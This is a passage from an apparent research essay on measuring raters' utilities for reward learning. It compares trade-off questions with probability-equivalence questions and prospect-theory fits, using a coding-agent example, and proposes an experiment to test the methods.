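Suppose the programmer expected the agent to finish, so finished code is her reference point. With the 1992 parameters, the weight on heads is 2.25 × 0.454, or about 1.02, and the weight on tails is 0.42. In the first question, she is indifferent when the second credit is $243 larger than the first. In the second question, she is indifferent when it is $971 larger. These amounts are both about 2.4 times the true differences of $100 and $400, so their ratio is still 1 to 4. The developer calculates 971 / (243 + 971) and correctly gives untouched code a utility of 0.8.

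The table shows how often she would choose the first option in each question if β were 0.02 per dollar.

| Difference between the credits | $100 | $250 | $500 | $750 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps "finished" instead of "untouched" | 77% | 48% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps "untouched" instead of "broken" | 100% | 100% | 98% | 87% | 44% | 9% |

If she chose less consistently, the percentages would fall more slowly from left to right, but they would still cross 50% at $243 and $971. With Bradley–Terry, less consistent choices would shrink the estimated differences in reward. The logistic curve still affects the estimates somewhat when the developer has only a few choices, so he should ask most of his questions near the credits where she switches.

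A standard probability-equivalence question would do much worse. She would have to state what chance of finished code, with broken code otherwise, is as good to her as untouched code for certain. If she takes untouched code as her reference point, she says about 96%. An agent that assumed she maximizes expected utility would then hand back a task it had a 90% chance of finishing, although attempting it has a utility of 0.9 and handing it back only 0.8.

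The trade-off result depends on her expecting the task to be finished. If her reference point is instead the untouched code, finishing the task is a gain and breaking the code is a loss, which violates the sign condition. She then switches at $138 and $971, and the developer records 0.88. This is still closer to the truth than 0.96, but loss aversion again distorts the estimate.

Treating credits as proportional to utility causes a smaller error. If the utility of credits followed a power function with the 1992 exponent of 0.88, and she still switched at $243 in the first question, she would switch at about $1,114 in the second. The developer would record 0.82. He could remove this error by first running an ordinary trade-off sequence over credits.

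### Asking only what the decision needs

The developer could find each switching point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Six choices narrow a $1,600 range to $25, so the two questions take 12 choices. But an agent may not need such a precise answer. If it has a 60% chance of finishing a particular task, it only has to determine whether the utility of untouched code is above or below 0.6.

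Suppose the programmer accepts "untouched" instead of "finished" for an extra $400, but refuses "broken" instead of "untouched" for an extra $600. If credits are proportional to utility, untouched code must have a utility above 600 / (400 + 600), or 0.6. These two choices are enough to show that the agent should hand the task back. If the agent later had a 90% chance of finishing, the developer could ask more questions.

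Computer scientists have developed this idea for rank-dependent utility. *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk* describes the utility and weighting functions with flexible curves instead of fixed formulas. Its first procedure assumes that the utility function is known, and a program asks questions that narrow down the weighting function until it can identify the best option. Hines and Larson's program likewise concentrates on the utilities that matter most for the decision.

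Choosing each question based on earlier answers has drawbacks. In the example, one careless choice out of two could lead the agent to break something, so the developer should repeat any choice that settles a serious decision. Raters who are paid according to their answers might also answer strategically to get questions that pay more.

### Comparing the three options

A developer could replace trade-off questions by fitting a full prospect theory model to each rater's choices, or by asking standard questions and correcting the answers with average parameters.

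| | Trade-off questions | Fitting prospect theory | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per rater | 12 choices in the coding example, or 2 for one decision | Dozens of choices (100 in Harrison and Swarthout's experiment) | One stated probability for each intermediate outcome |
| Main assumptions | Constant weights, the rank and sign conditions, a known utility scale for the gauge | The right formulas and reference point | Average weights and λ, with the sure outcome as reference point |
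| Likely failure | Raters find the lotteries hard, or see some outcomes as gains and others as losses | The fit mistakes curved utility for probability weighting, or the reverse | The result is wrong for unusual raters |
| Where researchers have tried it | Money and years of life | Money, and rewards for a simulated robot | Years of life and states of health |

Fitting all the parameters at once uses all the data and, unlike the trade-off method, also predicts what raters will choose. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It estimates five parameters from how often the models accept gambles: λ, two for the curvature of utility (one for gains and one for losses), and two for probability weighting, split the same way. The gambles include pure gains, pure losses and mixtures, in sizes from 20 to 200. This variety helps because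 several combinations of curvature and weighting can fit the answers to a single type of gamble.

A reward learner would also need to estimate a separate utility for each fixed outcome, such as broken code, because no utility curve relates these outcomes. Tung and colleagues estimated rewards and distortions together, but only with simulated users.

The average correction takes the least effort and suits a first check. It would work for the programmer in the example, turning her 96% back into 0.8, because she has exactly the parameters it assumes. Another programmer with the same utilities might follow expected utility and answer 80%. The formula would lower the second programmer's answer to 0.51, and the agent would start breaking code that she wanted it to leave alone.

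Trade-off questions seem most worthwhile when a few serious outcomes determine how much risk an agent should take. Asking them about every pair of chatbot answers would take far more work than the usual comparisons. A developer could instead ask them about a small set of answers, including some dangerous ones, and use the results to set the spacing between scores in a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons.

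### Imagined outcomes and tired raters

Wakker and Deneffe's participants imagined their operations and investments, and most raters would have to imagine the broken code. Actually paying the credits would not make the code outcomes real, and might lead raters to take the credits more seriously. If raters discount every imagined outcome by half, the discount reduces s in every question and cancels out. But if they find a poisoned patient harder to imagine than a spelling mistake, they will discount the poisoning more, and its measured utility will be too high.

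Reference points are a more serious problem, because a developer cannot observe them. He could tell one group of raters that the agent has promised to finish the task, so that anything less is a loss, and tell another group that nobody has worked on the code yet. If the two groups give different ratios when asked the same questions, they are probably using different reference points. He would then have to measure λ as well, or report a range of utilities instead of a single value.

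Fatigue can distort a rater's answers even if her opinions don't change. A tired rater may start to look only at the credit on tails, and so give heads less weight partway through the session. If all the questions about broken code came last, she would seem to mind broken code less than she does. Mixing the two types of question turns most of this bias into noise. The developer could also repeat a few early questions at the end and stop the session when the answers become erratic.

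### Pooling raters

Developers usually divide the work among many raters, so paired choices may come from different people. Suppose a second programmer has the same utilities as the first but follows expected utility. She would accept untouched code instead of finished code for an extra $100, and broken code instead of untouched code for an extra $400. The first programmer refuses to give up finished code for untouched code and an extra $200, while the second accepts broken code instead of untouched code for an extra $500. Someone who treated these as one person's choices would conclude that untouched code has a utility below 500 / (200 + 500), or 0.71, when its utility is 0.8 for both women.

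Each comparison therefore has to come from one person, or the model has to fit separate weights for each rater. The developer can then pool the resulting utilities. Wakker and Deneffe did something similar in their money experiment. When they expressed each answer as a fraction of that person's own range, the students' and researchers' answers no longer differed significantly.

Even correct utilities have no common unit across people. Setting broken code at 0 and finished code at 1 for everyone treats the difference as equally important to a hobbyist and to a hospital's programmer. Using dollars instead would give richer people more influence, since they would pay more for the same improvement. Developers have to decide how much each person counts, because this can't be inferred from people's choices between lotteries.

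### Training the raters

Instead of changing the questions, a developer could try to change how raters answer them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to answer as a reward learner assumes. Participants watched a vehicle on a grid. It lost a point for each move and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these scoring rules first, so the researchers knew which rewards a successful method should recover.

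In the first experiment, the screen showed some participants the points each path had earned and showed others how far each path fell short of the best decisions. Both groups' choices, from about 40 people each, fitted the corresponding model better than the control group's did. This is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the rewards.

In the second experiment, people learned to calculate the numbers themselves. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training again had significant effects. People trained to count points followed the intended model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices were no better. In a new game with different scoring rules, only the training in counting points still changed people's choices. The researchers suspect that the training in judging decisions had tired people out, and those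 participants did report more trouble concentrating.

Changing the question was easier but had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the decision-making question again had no significant effect. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people towards judging decisions, but not significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage.

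The researchers did not study attitudes to risk, although they suggest that their approach might extend to them. It would be useful to know whether training can teach raters to treat a 1% chance as 1%. Practice with trade-off questions has a more modest aim, since raters would only have to understand the lotteries and keep their probability weights constant. Training raters to follow expected utility would also impose one side of the dispute with Buchak on people who may disagree.

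### Putting lotteries to language models

Some developers use language models as raters, and researchers have begun asking such models about lotteries. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares the utility a model assigns to a lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The average gap was smaller in larger models, including when the model had to infer the probabilities from a description. If the gap became small enough, standard questions would measure a model's utilities well and trade-off questions would be unnecessary.

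Later work suggests that language models are closer to expected-utility maximisers than people are. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that the choices of nine models mostly followed expected value. Prospect theory still fitted eight of them best, partly because they preferred a sure amount to a lottery with the same average payoff. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the 1992 experiment. Correcting these models' answers with human averages would therefore introduce an error.

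The same study illustrates the problem with pooling. An alternative model explained the choices much better than utility models fitted to the pooled data, but not better than prospect theory fitted to each simulated participant separately. Its advantage over the pooled models could therefore be due to differences between participants.

For language models, the wording of a question may matter more than the numbers. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested whether models take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss, and found that the story around the choice mattered too. It also presented the decisions to the models in purely mathematical form. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports unstable decisions under epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. If a model gives "probably" a different weight in each question, the weights won't cancel.

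*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses a classic pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky. The first is a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $5, and the second uses the same amounts as losses. A model that takes the gamble in the first and the sure loss in the second behaves like many people, but the two choices don't separate its utilities from its probability weights. Trade-off questions could, and they would be easy to try because a developer can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without showing it the earlier answers. But the results would describe the model's utilities, which may differ from those of the people it stands in for.

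### An experiment

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* taught people scoring rules, which suggests a way to test whether trade-off questions improve a learned reward. Participants would play a game in which an agent can finish a job, leave it untouched or break something. They would learn the value of each outcome by playing, so that they couldn't multiply numbers from a table, and the developer would not see these values. Participants' pay would depend on the agent's later score.

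Four groups would then spend equal time answering questions. The first would make ordinary comparisons, which the developer would fit with a Bradley–Terry model. The second would answer probability-equivalence questions, and the developer would learn one reward from the raw answers and another from the corrected ones. The third would choose between many lotteries, and the developer would fit the parameters of prospect theory jointly to those choices. The fourth would answer trade-off questions. The groups need equal time because trade-off questions take longer and may produce noisier answers.

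The agent would use each learned reward to choose among new jobs, whose chances of success would range from 50% to 99%. These chances should differ from those in the questions, since a reward with the wrong utilities can still predict choices at the original probabilities. The main measure would be the agent's score under the values that participants had learned, scaled so that 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the best possible score.

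The groups would have to be larger than the nine or ten people in most of the rater-training experiments. In Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments, the standard deviation of probability-equivalence answers was as high as 0.19. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 57 people per group to detect an average difference of 0.1 in utility four times out of five. With ten per group, the difference would have to be about 0.24 to be detected as often.

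If the trade-off group's agent scored highest, developers would have a reason to use the harder questions. If the corrected probability-equivalence answers produced an equally good agent, the easier method would be enough, at least for group averages. If the uncorrected answers did too, the distortions would be too small to matter in this setting.

Success in a game would not show that the method works for values nobody has taught, so a second stage could use programmers and their own projects. Each programmer would see tasks on which the learned rewards disagree, such as a task with an 88% chance of success that one agent would attempt and another would hand back. If she simply voted, she would favour the agent that copies her caution, so she should first read the best arguments for both decisions, without knowing which method produced which decision. If she still wanted the agent to hand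 the task back, the trade-off reward would be wrong for her, even if it had performed best in the game.
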